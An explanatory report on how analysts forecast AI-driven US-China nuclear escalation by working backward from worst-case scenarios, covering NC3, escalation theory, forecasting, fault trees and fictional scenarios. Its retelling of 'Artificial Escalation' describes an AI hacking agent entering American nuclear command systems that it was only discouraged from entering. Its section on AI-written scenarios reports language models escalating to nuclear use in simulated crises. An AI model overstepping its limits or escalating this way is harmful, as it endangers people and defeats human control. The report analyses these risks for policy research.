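# Forecasting AI-driven nuclear escalation between the United States and China by working backward from worst-case scenarios

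## What the method is and the terms it uses

To study how artificial intelligence (AI) could help cause a nuclear war between the United States and China, some analysts work backward from worst-case scenarios. Each scenario describes a sequence of events in which one of the two countries uses nuclear weapons against the other. The analysts ask which conditions the scenario would require, and which trends in technology, military policy and politics would bring those conditions about. They then turn the trends into questions with a deadline and a checkable answer, and ask forecasters for probabilities. For example, a scenario might depend on a computer mistaking a radar echo for a missile. One condition is that a military has put such a computer into its warning system, and a forecaster can estimate the chance of that by a given year.

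The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, and Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, applied the method to this subject in September 2022. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes it briefly. IST imagined the worst cases and worked out which trends would have to converge to produce them. The two organizations then wrote questions about each trend.

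IST wanted to find useful confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps (such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile launch) that make rivals less likely to misread each other. Another IST study, *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), lists the main candidates: promises to keep AI out of certain weapons, shared safety standards, training for policymakers, and better communications in a crisis. The 2022 forecasts fall well short of identifying useful measures. They cover trends such as the adoption of AI in nuclear command, and none gives the probability that a particular measure would succeed or that a nuclear war would occur.

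Other groups have since worked backward from an outcome too. In *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Hu, Kamel and Story (2025) started from the probability of nuclear use by 2030 and traced back to the events that raise it most. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) started from human extinction caused by AI and asked experts which earlier events would most change their view of how likely it is.

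### Nuclear command and the fear of a disarming strike

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, networks, people and procedures that a nuclear-armed state needs to detect an attack, decide what to do and send orders to its forces. It must ensure that weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use, which specialists call positive control, and that they never go off otherwise, which they call negative control. These requirements can conflict. A lock that opens only with a code from the capital strengthens negative control, but it weakens positive control if an enemy destroys the capital before the code is sent.

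In their 2023 study, Wehsener and colleagues quote nuclear specialists Vipin Narang and Ankit Panda on how states tend to favor either negative or positive control. A breakdown probably means that nothing launches if negative control dominates, but it may cause a launch if positive control dominates to excess. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), China's State Council Information Office describes a system with strong negative control, in which command is highly centralized and units act strictly on the orders of the Central Military Commission, which heads the armed forces. Outsiders can check little of this official account.

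AI could upset this balance. The IST study raises the concern that militaries will use AI to detect signals and advise commanders, and that an adversary could then corrupt the data it runs on. Commanders who no longer trust their own information may feel more pressure to fire while they still can.

Deterrence between nuclear-armed states depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. In the late 1950s, many eminent people compared two nuclear powers to scorpions in a bottle and thought all-out war was nearly obsolete. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the US research institute RAND, questioned in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* whether deterrence followed so automatically once both sides had the bomb. An enemy might destroy most of a country's weapons on the ground. Strategists call an attack with that aim a counterforce strike.

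Deterrence therefore depends on how many weapons would survive an enemy's first strike. In *The strategy of conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling starts with the number of surviving missiles needed for the retaliation to be punishing enough, then works backward to the number a state should own. With invented figures, if 50 surviving missiles are enough and an attacker can destroy 90% of the state's missiles, the state needs 500. If the attacker can destroy 95%, it needs 1,000. By this logic, a treaty that cuts both arsenals can make a surprise attack more tempting. This is a bigger problem for China, which has about 620 warheads by the estimate of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), than for the United States, which has several times as many.

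A state that doubts its second strike has a reason to shoot early in a crisis, and its rival knows this. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two entirely rational players' fear of each other's fear could raise an initially low probability of attack, even if neither wanted a war. Suppose Washington sees a small chance that Beijing will strike. That gives Washington a small reason to strike first. Beijing can work this out, so it now has more to fear than it did at the start, and Washington can work that out too.

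On paper, China answers such fears with no first use, its declared policy of never being the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". The United States has made no such pledge. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a United Nations committee on October 16, 2026 that China's policy has not changed and will not change, according to Xinhua's *中国裁军大使：反对一些国家歪曲抹黑中国核政策* (2026).

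A state that keeps a promise not to use nuclear weapons first depends entirely on its second strike, so the promise gives China a strong reason to protect its forces and improve its early warning. Business Standard's *What China's nuclear turn means for India*, a commentary from November 2026, argues that China is moving toward launch on warning, a posture in which a state launches its missiles once sensors detect an incoming attack. Decision time then falls from hours to minutes. Launching on warning arguably keeps the promise if the attack is real, but if the sensors are wrong, the launch is the first use of nuclear weapons.

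### How a conflict escalates

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. *Dangerous Thresholds* (RAND, 2008) classifies escalation by how it comes about. A state escalates deliberately when it knowingly crosses a threshold, expecting to gain, as Germany did in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to strangle the British economy.

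Inadvertent escalation also begins with an intentional act, but the state that commits it does not foresee how the other side will take it. In late 1950, United Nations forces drove north into North Korea. Washington considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China sent in its army, and the war went on for more than two years. Historians long assumed that the approach to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, had provoked Beijing. Chinese records later suggested that the real threshold was the 38th parallel, far to the south. Scholars needed decades and access to those records to find evidence of this threshold, so a general is unlikely to recognize one in time during a campaign.

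Accidental escalation starts with something nobody in command intended. For example, German bombers hit London by mistake on August 24, 1940. Britain raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities through the winter.

The RAND researchers retell an example of inadvertent nuclear escalation that the political scientist Barry Posen worked out in the 1980s. In a conventional war in Europe, NATO would attack Soviet air-defense radars and missile submarines for ordinary military reasons. Soviet leaders would see their warning system and their means of retaliation shrink at the same time. They might conclude that an American first strike would soon leave them helpless, and use nuclear weapons before that happened. *Dangerous Thresholds* finds a similar risk between the United States and China, because both militaries' doctrines emphasized surprise,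 speed and deep strikes, with little regard for how the other side might react.

The scheme is useful for IST's search mainly because each type of escalation calls for different remedies. Threats can deter a deliberate act, but they can't prevent one side from crossing a line it doesn't know about. To prevent that, each side has to learn where the other's lines are. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, training and clear orders. The remedies can also interfere with one another. The RAND researchers warn that a confidence-building measure meant to prevent misunderstanding may signal a reluctance to fight at higher levels of violence, and so encourage an adversary to escalate on purpose.

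A launch ordered on a false alarm is hard to place in this scheme. It looks deliberate because a leader gives the order, but the RAND researchers note that it resembles an accident in some ways. For their 2022 questions, Wehsener and colleagues used a narrower definition from Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler, under which a strike is deliberate only if the attacker bases the decision on accurate information, so a launch on a false alarm does not count. Readers comparing these studies need to know which definition each one uses, because false alarms are a large part of the worry about AI in warning systems.

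There is also a dispute over how often wars start inadvertently. The essay *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that such wars are rare, and that history has few examples of conflicts that began without policymakers' authorization. This is a fair reason not to treat every near-collision at sea as a near-catastrophe. But leaders can also authorize a war that the other side provoked without meaning to. For example, American escalation in Korea was inadvertent even though China's leaders authorized their intervention, because Washington had not understood that its advance would bring China into the war.

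### Scenarios, forecasts and thin data

A scenario is a story about how something could happen. Even a very improbable scenario can be worth writing, because it may expose a weakness that someone can fix. A forecast is a probability for a specified event, and anyone can score it once the outcome is known. One common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 20% scores 0.64 and one who gave it 70% scores 0.09. A single result proves little, but over hundreds of questions, the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20% should happen about a fifth of the time. Nobody can score a scenario this way. Adding detail can make a story more gripping, but it also makes the story less probable, because each detail is one more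 thing that has to come true.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) gave experts and forecasters one-page descriptions of crises set in 2029, each with twenty-five people already dead, and asked how likely each crisis was to get worse. Participants did not have to believe that any of the crises would occur.

The people who answered IST's questions are Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus draws from the most accurate 2% of forecasters on its platform. Other projects use "superforecasters", a label that the company Good Judgment gives to people with outstanding records. Projects usually report the median of a group's answers, which is the middle value when the answers are sorted. If five people say 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 30%, the median is 1%, while the average is 6.7%, almost entirely because of the 30% answer. Wehsener and colleagues justify using the median by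 pointing to the forecasters' good calibration. The Carnegie Endowment researchers used it because their participants' estimates typically spanned many orders of magnitude, so an average would mostly have reflected the highest ones. However, the median hides the 30% answer, even though the person who gave it may know something the others don't.

Forecasters like to start with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. To forecast Chinese military action in contested territory, the Metaculus team started with China's past border fights and then adjusted for recent news. If an event has happened in four of the last forty years, 10% a year is a sensible starting estimate. That gives about a 41% chance of at least one such event over five years, if the years are independent.

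This first step nearly fails for nuclear war. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. The Carnegie researchers point out that even that case is a doubtful guide, because Japan did not know the weapons existed and so could not be forced to surrender by the prospect of their use. Since 1945, nuclear use has been even remotely plausible in only a handful of crises, above all the Cuban missile crisis. A RAND study quoted by OODA Loop observes that there has never been a major war between nuclear-armed states.

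Eighty years without nuclear use is compatible with annual risks that differ by a factor of ten or more. The probability of eighty years without use is 92% if the annual risk is 0.1%, 45% if it is 1%, and 9% if it is 3%. Even 9% is too high to rule out a 3% annual risk. A forecaster's excellent score on elections or border clashes is also only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting nuclear escalation, because there have been too few nuclear wars or near misses for forecasters to have tested themselves on.

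### Conditional probability

Working backward breaks one nearly unanswerable question into several easier ones, then combines the answers using conditional probability, the probability of one event if another has happened. P(U|Q) means the probability of U given Q. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence in fall 2022 saw a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The estimate applied only if the encirclement happened, so it was not a 50% chance of nuclear use overall. Because Russia withdrew from the city that November, the condition was never met and nobody can check the estimate against an outcome.

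Let U be the outcome of ultimate interest, here nuclear use between the United States and China, and let Q be an earlier event. The law of total probability connects them:

P(U) = P(Q) × P(U|Q) + P(not Q) × P(U|not Q)

In an invented example, Q is the event that both countries rely on AI to judge whether an attack is under way, and it has a 20% chance. The chance of nuclear use is 3% if Q happens and 1% if it does not. The overall chance of nuclear use, P(U), is then 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 1.4%. Q triples the chance of nuclear use, but more than half of the total risk (0.8 of the 1.4 percentage points) comes from cases where Q does not happen. Showing that the trends in a scenario are unlikely to converge therefore does not show that nuclear use is unlikely, because there may be other routes to it. Hu and colleagues publish real figures of this kind: 3.4% if the United States deploys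 nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific, 1.1% if it does not, and 1.3% overall.

Preventing Q would lower the risk from 1.4% to 1% only if Q causes the extra danger. Both governments might rush AI into their warning systems because relations had already turned hostile, and that hostility might account for most of the difference between 3% and 1%. A treaty against the AI would then lower the risk by much less than 0.4 percentage points. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal, which is reasonable if the aim is to find warning signs. Choosing a confidence-building measure is harder, because it requires estimating how the probability of U would change if someone intervened to change Q.

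## How worst-case scenarios are written

A worst-case scenario has a starting crisis, assumptions about each side's forces and technology, a chain of decisions, and an end point. *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) sets out these parts unusually clearly. One of its scenarios begins with a collision off Taiwan and ends in a limited nuclear exchange. Johnson lists the assumptions before telling the story, so a reader can reject one without having to argue about the plot. Two of them are that both countries have put AI into nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) to advise on strategy, and that China's arsenal has grown enough that Washington accepts that each country can devastate the other.

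A scenario's starting assumptions often determine how it ends. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the think tank CSIS, gives an example from wargames, in which people play out a conflict. If the game starts with China fully mobilized and American forces out of position, China always wins. Likewise, an author who starts a nuclear scenario with both arsenals on high alert and no working hotline needs only a small accident to get to a war.

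Authors also differ in how they choose a story. In 2022, IST started from the ending it feared. Johnson starts from a theory about deterrence that he wants to challenge, and follows the rules in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age* (Johnson, 2022). Under these rules, the technology must already exist or be expected soon, and the author must state the assumptions and what evidence would count against them. The chain of causes should be short, because events could take a different course at each extra link.

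### Crossing two uncertainties

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) used a more systematic method in April 2025, when it brought more than 60 people to Washington for a one-day workshop. According to IST's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025), they included officials who run American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir. The exercise they worked through, IST's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, builds four scenarios by combining two uncertainties about the next five years: how far AI will enter NC3, and how strong the international norms on its use will be.

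| | Strong norms | Weak norms |
|---|---|---|
| **Much AI in NC3** | AI Stability Zone | AI Arms Race |
| **Little AI in NC3** | Human-Controlled Stability | Asymmetric Instability (the United States and China hold back, but Russia, Pakistan and North Korea don't) |

In the AI Stability Zone scenario, AI filters warnings and advises commanders, but the nuclear powers have agreed that it may not change or recommend target lists, and only humans can order a launch. In Human-Controlled Stability, states limit AI to supporting jobs such as maintenance and logistics, though some analysts suspect that it has spread into intelligence work anyway. In the AI Arms Race, nuclear-armed states let AI update target lists in real time, with no common safety standards. Decision times shrink, and hackers can feed the systems false data. In Asymmetric Instability, hastily built systems in Russia, Pakistan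 and North Korea raise false alarms, and the more careful powers wonder how long they can keep holding back.

IST does not rank the four scenarios. The AI Arms Race is surely the worst for the United States and China, as the only one in which both governments rely heavily on AI for nuclear operations without any agreed limits. In Asymmetric Instability, both governments have restrained themselves and the danger starts elsewhere, but that scenario could easily turn into the AI Arms Race if either government abandoned its restraint.

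Both stable worlds follow near-disasters involving AI. In the AI Stability Zone, governments cooperate because AI errors nearly led to nuclear use over Ukraine and Taiwan. In Human-Controlled Stability, they hold back partly because AI misread military exercises and nearly set off real attacks. IST mentions no such scare in the AI Arms Race. The good outcomes in this exercise therefore depend partly on luck, because something has to go wrong badly enough to frighten governments but not badly enough to start a war.

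The grid makes authors consider combinations they might otherwise skip, such as heavy use of AI under strict rules, but it does not show how a war would start. IST asked participants which events would lead to each world by 2030, but readers need a full narrative to see how a crisis turns nuclear.

### "Artificial Escalation"

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, made a short film about a nuclear war over Taiwan and published the timeline behind it. The institute's *Artificial Escalation* refers readers to the 2022 IST and Metaculus forecasts for the likelihood of some parts of its scenario.

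The scenario assumes that by 2032 the United States has added an AI called TLDR to its military command network. TLDR merges data from ships, satellites, radars and social media, and recommends actions. Its developers trained it until its advice closely matched that of human experts. China has a similar system, TLDR-China. Other assumptions have little to do with AI. Washington has given Taiwan cruise missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, and refuses inspections. China has dropped its no-first-use policy and adopted a policy of launching on warning. The two militaries have no communication channel that either would trust in a crisis.

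At 2:18 a.m. US Mountain Time on October 26, a Chinese drone malfunctions and strays into Taiwanese airspace. Taiwan's commanders pick one of TLDR's options and shoot it down. China's cyber command has wanted an excuse to test an AI hacking agent and has made the test a priority for TLDR-China, which then proposes it. The agent gets into Taiwan's network, then the American one, and finally American NC3, which it enters by sending a carefully crafted fax to a machine in Nebraska. The agent's developers had discouraged it from entering nuclear systems but had not blocked it from doing so.

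After an American operator accepts TLDR's request for a higher alert, the machines mostly react to each other for about twenty seconds. A Chinese system that monitors American NC3 goes on higher alert. TLDR detects this and readies American and Taiwanese missile defenses, which it is allowed to do without human approval. Chinese experts have taught their system that the United States would ready its missile defenses early in a first strike. (American planners leave this step until late to avoid alarming China.) The Chinese system orders mobile missiles to disperse, and American sensors detect the order almost at once.

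When humans rejoin the process, they mostly do what the machines suggest. TLDR has had almost no training on anything like this crisis, but it recommends DEFCON 2, one step below the highest American alert level, and officers treat this as an order. Chinese officers accept TLDR-China's advice to move small underwater drones closer to the American missile submarines they have been following. One drone gets too close to the USS Nebraska, which fires a decoy torpedo. The drone, programmed to blow itself up to avoid capture, explodes and sinks the submarine with its 162 warheads.

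The president then approves an AI-aided cyberattack that disables 176 warheads on China's newer land-based missiles. Taiwan, by now under attack, fires 34 conventionally armed cruise missiles at bases on the mainland. Beijing can't tell what the missiles carry and has just lost part of its arsenal, so it concludes that an American first strike is under way. At 3:51 a.m., 93 minutes after the drone strayed, China begins launching its remaining 376 land-based warheads, and the United States launches 699 in response.

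In this scenario, the war depends most on the American cyberattack on China's missiles. Without it, the 34 cruise missiles would look much more like retaliation by Taiwan. China's commanders don't know that the submarine has sunk, so they see no obvious provocation for the cyberattack. AI accounts for the false alarms, the sunken submarine and the tool used for the sabotage, but its speed has little to do with the decision to attack. The president approves the plan after a furious debate among advisers, believing that disabling another country's nuclear weapons is a proportionate response.

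### Johnson's Taiwan Strait stories

Johnson thinks small wars between nuclear powers always carry some risk of nuclear use that nobody controls, and wrote two stories set in 2030 to show how AI might add to that risk. Scholars use the term "stability–instability paradox" for the idea that if neither of two nuclear powers dares to start an all-out war, each may feel freer to start a small one. The usual reading, which Johnson disputes, is that the small war stays small because both sides know where the red lines are.

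In the first story, a "flash war", the American system is SPRS and the Chinese one is SIAS. Both governments rushed their systems into service, and the Americans did so before they had finished testing. At 6:30 one morning, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel and sinks it. Bots and deepfakes inflame the crisis. Automated Chinese military logistics systems start up, and mobile nuclear launchers appear to move. At 7:20, SPRS recommends a show of force, and five minutes later the White House sends an autonomous bomber over the strait. SIAS detects heavy communications traffic between the Pentagon and its Pacific command, warns of an American attack, and at 7:45 recommends a conventional strike on American forces in places like Guam. Chinese leaders approve the strike within five minutes. At 7:55, SPRS warns Washington of the coming attack and recommends a limited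 nuclear response. Millions die in the exchange that follows.

The humans defer to AI most clearly at 7:50, when Chinese leaders who have come to depend on SIAS accept its assessment of American intentions. But the story depends on what happens after 7:55, when the United States apparently decides to use nuclear weapons first, against a conventional attack. This step is the least plausible and the least explained. Johnson goes straight from the recommendation to the aftermath, without showing why a president would agree or why anyone would take nuclear advice from SPRS, a system designed for logistics, cyber operations and other non-lethal work.

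In the second scenario, machines fight alongside people. China invades Taiwan with stealth fighters and swarms of partly autonomous drones. Some of the drones receive a distress signal from Chinese underwater vehicles that have detected an American carrier group. The drones are too far away to reach their commanders, so they attack without human instruction. A swarm then cripples the USS Ronald Reagan. The Pentagon sends a bomber, escorted by drones, to hit the Yulin naval base on Hainan. An AI co-pilot picks the weapons and the timing, but humans have approved the list of targets. China's nuclear-armed submarines are based at Yulin, so Beijing takes the raid as an attack on its nuclear deterrent. It strikes American bases in Japan and Guam with conventional weapons and sets off a nuclear device high above the sea near Hawaii as a warning.

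This scenario is easier to believe. Its turning point is the choice of Yulin as a target, the same kind of mistake as NATO's attacks on Soviet missile submarines in Posen's example. The drones' decision brings the United States in sooner and angrier, but a Chinese captain could have made the same one.

In each of these three stories, AI misleads, hurries or provokes people, and people order the nuclear strikes. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, criticizes researchers and policymakers for fixating on AI launching nuclear weapons and neglecting more realistic threats, but that criticism doesn't apply to these stories.

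### Five ways for AI to lead to nuclear use

The worst cases that analysts have written or warned about involve five main mechanisms, and most stories combine several of them.

False warning is the oldest scenario and does not require AI. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts that in September 1983 a Soviet early warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. AI might make such errors rarer and give leaders more time by detecting real attacks sooner. The fear is that it will also produce convincing errors of its own, in a system that leaves people less time to doubt them. Johnson's flash war is an example, with eighty-five minutes between the collision and the advice to use nuclear weapons.

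AI could also make nuclear forces easier to find. Sethi's *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* puts this first among four ways military AI could destabilize deterrence. The underwater drones in "Artificial Escalation" are an example. They are dangerous even if they never attack, because a country can no longer rely on a submarine for a second strike if an enemy can follow it.

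Autonomous weapons could widen a conventional clash. In Johnson's invasion story, autonomous drones attack a carrier, and the commanders who would have to de-escalate learn of it only afterward.

A cyber operation run by AI might reach nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. In a scenario from Johnson's 2022 article, a US cyber operation increases the danger it was meant to assess. China announces an exercise that simulates a limited nuclear strike on Taiwan, moves missiles out of their garrisons and hardens its command networks. To find out whether this is really an exercise, the United States activates an AI-assisted spying program that it had hidden in those networks. China detects the program because it has just hardened the networks. It can't tell whether the United States is spying or preparing to attack, so it assumes the worst and puts its nuclear forces on high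 alert.

Finally, a state might attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead in AI. Neither Johnson nor the Future of Life Institute uses this mechanism in the stories above. Israel set a precedent in 1981 when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor to keep Iraq from building a nuclear bomb. A government that feared its rival's AI as much might sabotage or bomb the rival's data centers. Unlike Iraq, the United States and China could both retaliate with nuclear weapons. Sethi describes a related but milder danger, in which one side believes that AI has given it an advantage and the other adopts riskier nuclear postures to avoid being neutralized.

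These mechanisms overlap a great deal. A hacker inside NC3 can cause a false warning. A drone that follows a submarine is both a sensor and an autonomous weapon. A government that expected a rival's AI to find its submarines would have more reason to bomb the rival's data centers. "Artificial Escalation" uses every mechanism except the attack on a rival's AI. Adding up a separate probability for each mechanism would therefore count some wars two or three times.

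### Do scenarios replace thinking about probability?

*The Rise of the Futurists*, by political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Amy Nelson (2020), raises a general objection to stories like these. It argues that when policymakers can't estimate the probability of an AI disaster, they often switch to "possibilistic" thinking, considering how bad an event would be and setting aside how likely it is. But people who read a vivid story still judge how likely it is, usually badly. Frightening stories make them neglect probability, and the first story they hear can anchor their later thinking. They also tend to find a story more likely when it has more detail. Suppose a war like the one in the film "Artificial Escalation" takes ten steps, each with even odds once the previous ones have happened. The whole sequence then has about one chance in a thousand, but few viewers would estimate it that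 low.

A bad scenario can also do harm. Montgomery and Nelson cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, who pointed out that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was very unlikely. Planning for such an attack encourages a country to keep its missiles ready to fire immediately, which makes accidental war more likely. Stories about AI and nuclear war could do similar harm if, for example, a general watches "Artificial Escalation" and decides that the United States needs a better version of TLDR.

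Montgomery and Nelson propose a "minimal rewrite of the future," in which a scenario changes as little as possible about technology, organizations and politics. "Artificial Escalation" falls well short of this standard because it requires China to reverse its nuclear policy, the United States to arm Taiwan with missiles of uncertain payload, and both militaries to install ambitious AI throughout their command systems within a few years. Montgomery and Nelson are especially doubtful that armed forces would adopt AI so smoothly. The 2025 workshop gave them some support. IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, said afterwards that procurement can't keep up with innovation and that NC3 operators distrust the new tools, although he still expected AI to gradually enter many parts of the system.

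However, the result of the test depends on when one applies it. In 2020, Montgomery and Nelson treated machine learning methods that did not yet exist as too speculative. A strict reader then might well have rejected a story about generals who consult a language model, which is now an ordinary premise.

The main reply is that data can't reveal a kind of event that has never happened. Johnson declines to give probabilities in the 2022 article because there are no nuclear wars to count and because statistical models miss sudden changes in how states behave. Montgomery and Nelson accept much of this. They note that American agencies failed to act on warnings about aircraft as weapons before September 11, 2001 because they considered such a plot highly unlikely. They also praise Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, which showed that hospitals had no spare capacity and officials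 had few options, findings that didn't depend on knowing the probability of an attack.

The reply works for scenarios used to find weaknesses, but not for claims about likelihood, and Johnson makes some of those too. Johnson hypothesizes in the flash war scenario that AI in nuclear systems makes unintentional nuclear use more likely, all else being equal, and concludes that the article's stories support the view that small wars tend to carry nuclear risk. But Johnson chose how the stories end, and an equally skilled author could write one in which SIAS correctly identifies the bomber flight as a bluff and no war follows. A story can show that a path to war exists, but judging whether AI makes war more likely also requires knowing how many wars AI would prevent.

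### Scenarios written by AI

Language models can now produce such stories in bulk. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises, and each game produced a new scenario. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that 95% of the 21 games involved tactical nuclear use and 76% involved threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence.

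Leo Keay, a doctoral researcher at King's College London, where Payne also works, thinks such abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation, but that better ones would be valuable. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, describes how Keay supplies an AI model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and makes it weigh escalation against restraint. Keay then runs the same crisis hundreds of times under varying conditions. One of the crises is a US–China conflict over Taiwan in 2030. In these simulations, nuclear first use tends to come when a side is about to lose the regional war, well before its survival as a state is in doubt. It usually stays limited and seldom brings a clear victory. Keay says the runs are meant to map possible pathways, and that asking AI to predict who will use nuclear weapons is the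 wrong test.

In *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, Johnson (2026) argues that generative AI blurs the difference between exploring what could happen and forecasting what will. If a model repeatedly produces an unlikely path to war, planners may come to see that path as normal. The model may also label an ambiguous act as hostile in confident language. If a government then acts on that label, its rival may respond in a way that appears to confirm it.

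In another of Johnson's fictional crises, set in 2028, an American system called Starfire estimates an 82% probability of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. An intelligence officer suggests that the Chinese movements could be a drill. The admiral in charge imagines explaining the loss of Guam to Congress, and American forces go on higher alert. China's system detects the change and puts the chance of an American strike at 91%. China mobilizes its missile brigades, and Starfire raises its estimate to 95%. Johnson wrote these scenarios with the help of ChatGPT and other models, partly to show how these models represent a crisis.

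Keay and Johnson disagree partly because Keay has in mind researchers with months to think, while Johnson mostly has in mind commanders with hours. But Johnson's worry that unlikely wars will come to seem normal also applies to research offices, and Keay's article gives some reason for it. After saying that the goal is not prediction, Keay reports where nuclear use is "most plausible" and how escalation usually goes. A planner would naturally read these claims about frequency as forecasts. Keay adds that exercises with human players led to the same conclusion, but this is weaker confirmation than it sounds because the simulations drew on lessons from such exercises.

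Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study wargames, take a position between the two. They argue that games between language models provide data about the models but very little about the people who would run a real crisis. They would still use AI to draft scenarios, look for holes in them and prepare material for human players. They suggest that the models escalate so readily because the writing on nuclear strategy they learn from is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down or accept defeat. If they are right, Keay's hope of examining millions of scenarios instead of a handful is less promising, because the paths missing from the literature could be missing from all of them.

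## Working backward from a scenario to its conditions

Planners worked backward from imagined futures long before anyone applied the idea to AI and nuclear war, but they usually started from futures they wanted. In *Futures under glass*, Robinson (1990) proposed this method, called backcasting, for environment and development problems that unfold over 20 to 100 years. For example, a government that wants its country to burn no coal by 2060 might ask what would have to be in place by 2050, by 2040, and so on back to the present.

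Working backward is harder from a future that everyone wants to avoid than from one they want to reach. A planner who wants to stop burning coal needs only one route that works, but preventing a nuclear war means considering every route to it. Engineers keep track of many routes at once with a fault tree, a method Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the American Minuteman nuclear missile.

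A fault tree starts with a failure, called the top event, and breaks it down into causes. AND joins causes that must all occur, and OR joins causes that are each enough alone. For example, a room goes dark if the bulb fails OR the power fails, and the power fails if the grid goes down AND the backup generator doesn't start. Probabilities multiply at an AND and, when small, roughly add at an OR. If the grid goes down on 2% of evenings and the generator then fails to start one time in ten, the power fails on 0.2% of evenings. If the bulb fails on another 1%, the room goes dark on about 1.2%.

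Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, notes that engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight use this kind of analysis to estimate the risk of catastrophes that have never happened, but that it is hard to apply to nuclear deterrence. One difficulty is that nobody can repeatedly test how a president would act in a nuclear crisis, the way engineers can test a generator.

### A fault tree for nuclear war by mistake

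*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) starts with a nuclear launch by the United States or Russia in response to a false warning of attack, and works backward to the conditions that could lead to it.

The model follows the steps American officers take to handle an alarm. When one kind of sensor, such as a satellite, picks up a possible attack, operators hold a conference to check it. If a second kind, such as radar, also detects it, they hold a second, more serious conference. If they have high confidence in the warning, a third conference brings in the president, who may have only minutes to decide. From 1977 to 1983, the United States held between 43 and 255 conferences a year at the first level, and either none or two at the second. No known American alarm has reached the third. Russia came closest in 1995, when its radars picked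 up a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a submarine-launched missile, and its leaders decided not to respond.

At the top of the tree, an OR joins two cases: a launch in a calm period and a launch in a crisis. Under each case, an AND requires a serious false alarm, officers who pass it up to the national leaders, and leaders who order a launch. The crisis case can also begin with a first-level alarm, because Barrett and colleagues assume that officers in a crisis may treat even that as serious if nobody can explain it in time. They also assume that Russia's procedures are roughly the same as America's.

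They gave each input a range instead of a single value and ran the model 10,000 times with random draws from those ranges. The mean chance of such a launch was 2% per year, and the median was 0.9%. The middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold range.

Much of this uncertainty comes from inputs that nobody can observe. No leader has ever launched on a false alarm, so Barrett and colleagues used a statistical rule that starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusts for what has happened. After one alarm with no launch, the rule still gives an average chance of one in three that leaders would launch at the next, which seems far too high. They accept that some of their inputs are probably overestimates, but add that the tree omits many ways for things to go wrong, so the total could still be too low.

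Their finding that crises account for about half of the risk is more useful than the total. They assume that a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 most likely happens once in 50 years and lasts between 13 and 30 days, so the two countries would spend less than 0.2% of the time in one. By these figures, a day of crisis is hundreds of times as dangerous as an ordinary day.

The researchers also use the tree to compare remedies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check an alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. Taking both countries' forces off alert half the time would reduce it from 0.9% to 0.5%. These comparisons are more reliable than the totals because a mistake in an estimate, such as how often leaders would launch, affects all three numbers in much the same way.

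### What IST published of its reasoning

Wehsener and colleagues describe this step in one sentence of their 2022 report. They asked when and where AI could enter NC3, and at which points it could clearly change how a conflict escalates. They arrived at three groups of trends, the first on the integration of AI into nuclear systems and the second on tensions between the United States and China. The third concerns shifts in China's nuclear policy, although IST called it "nuclear use".

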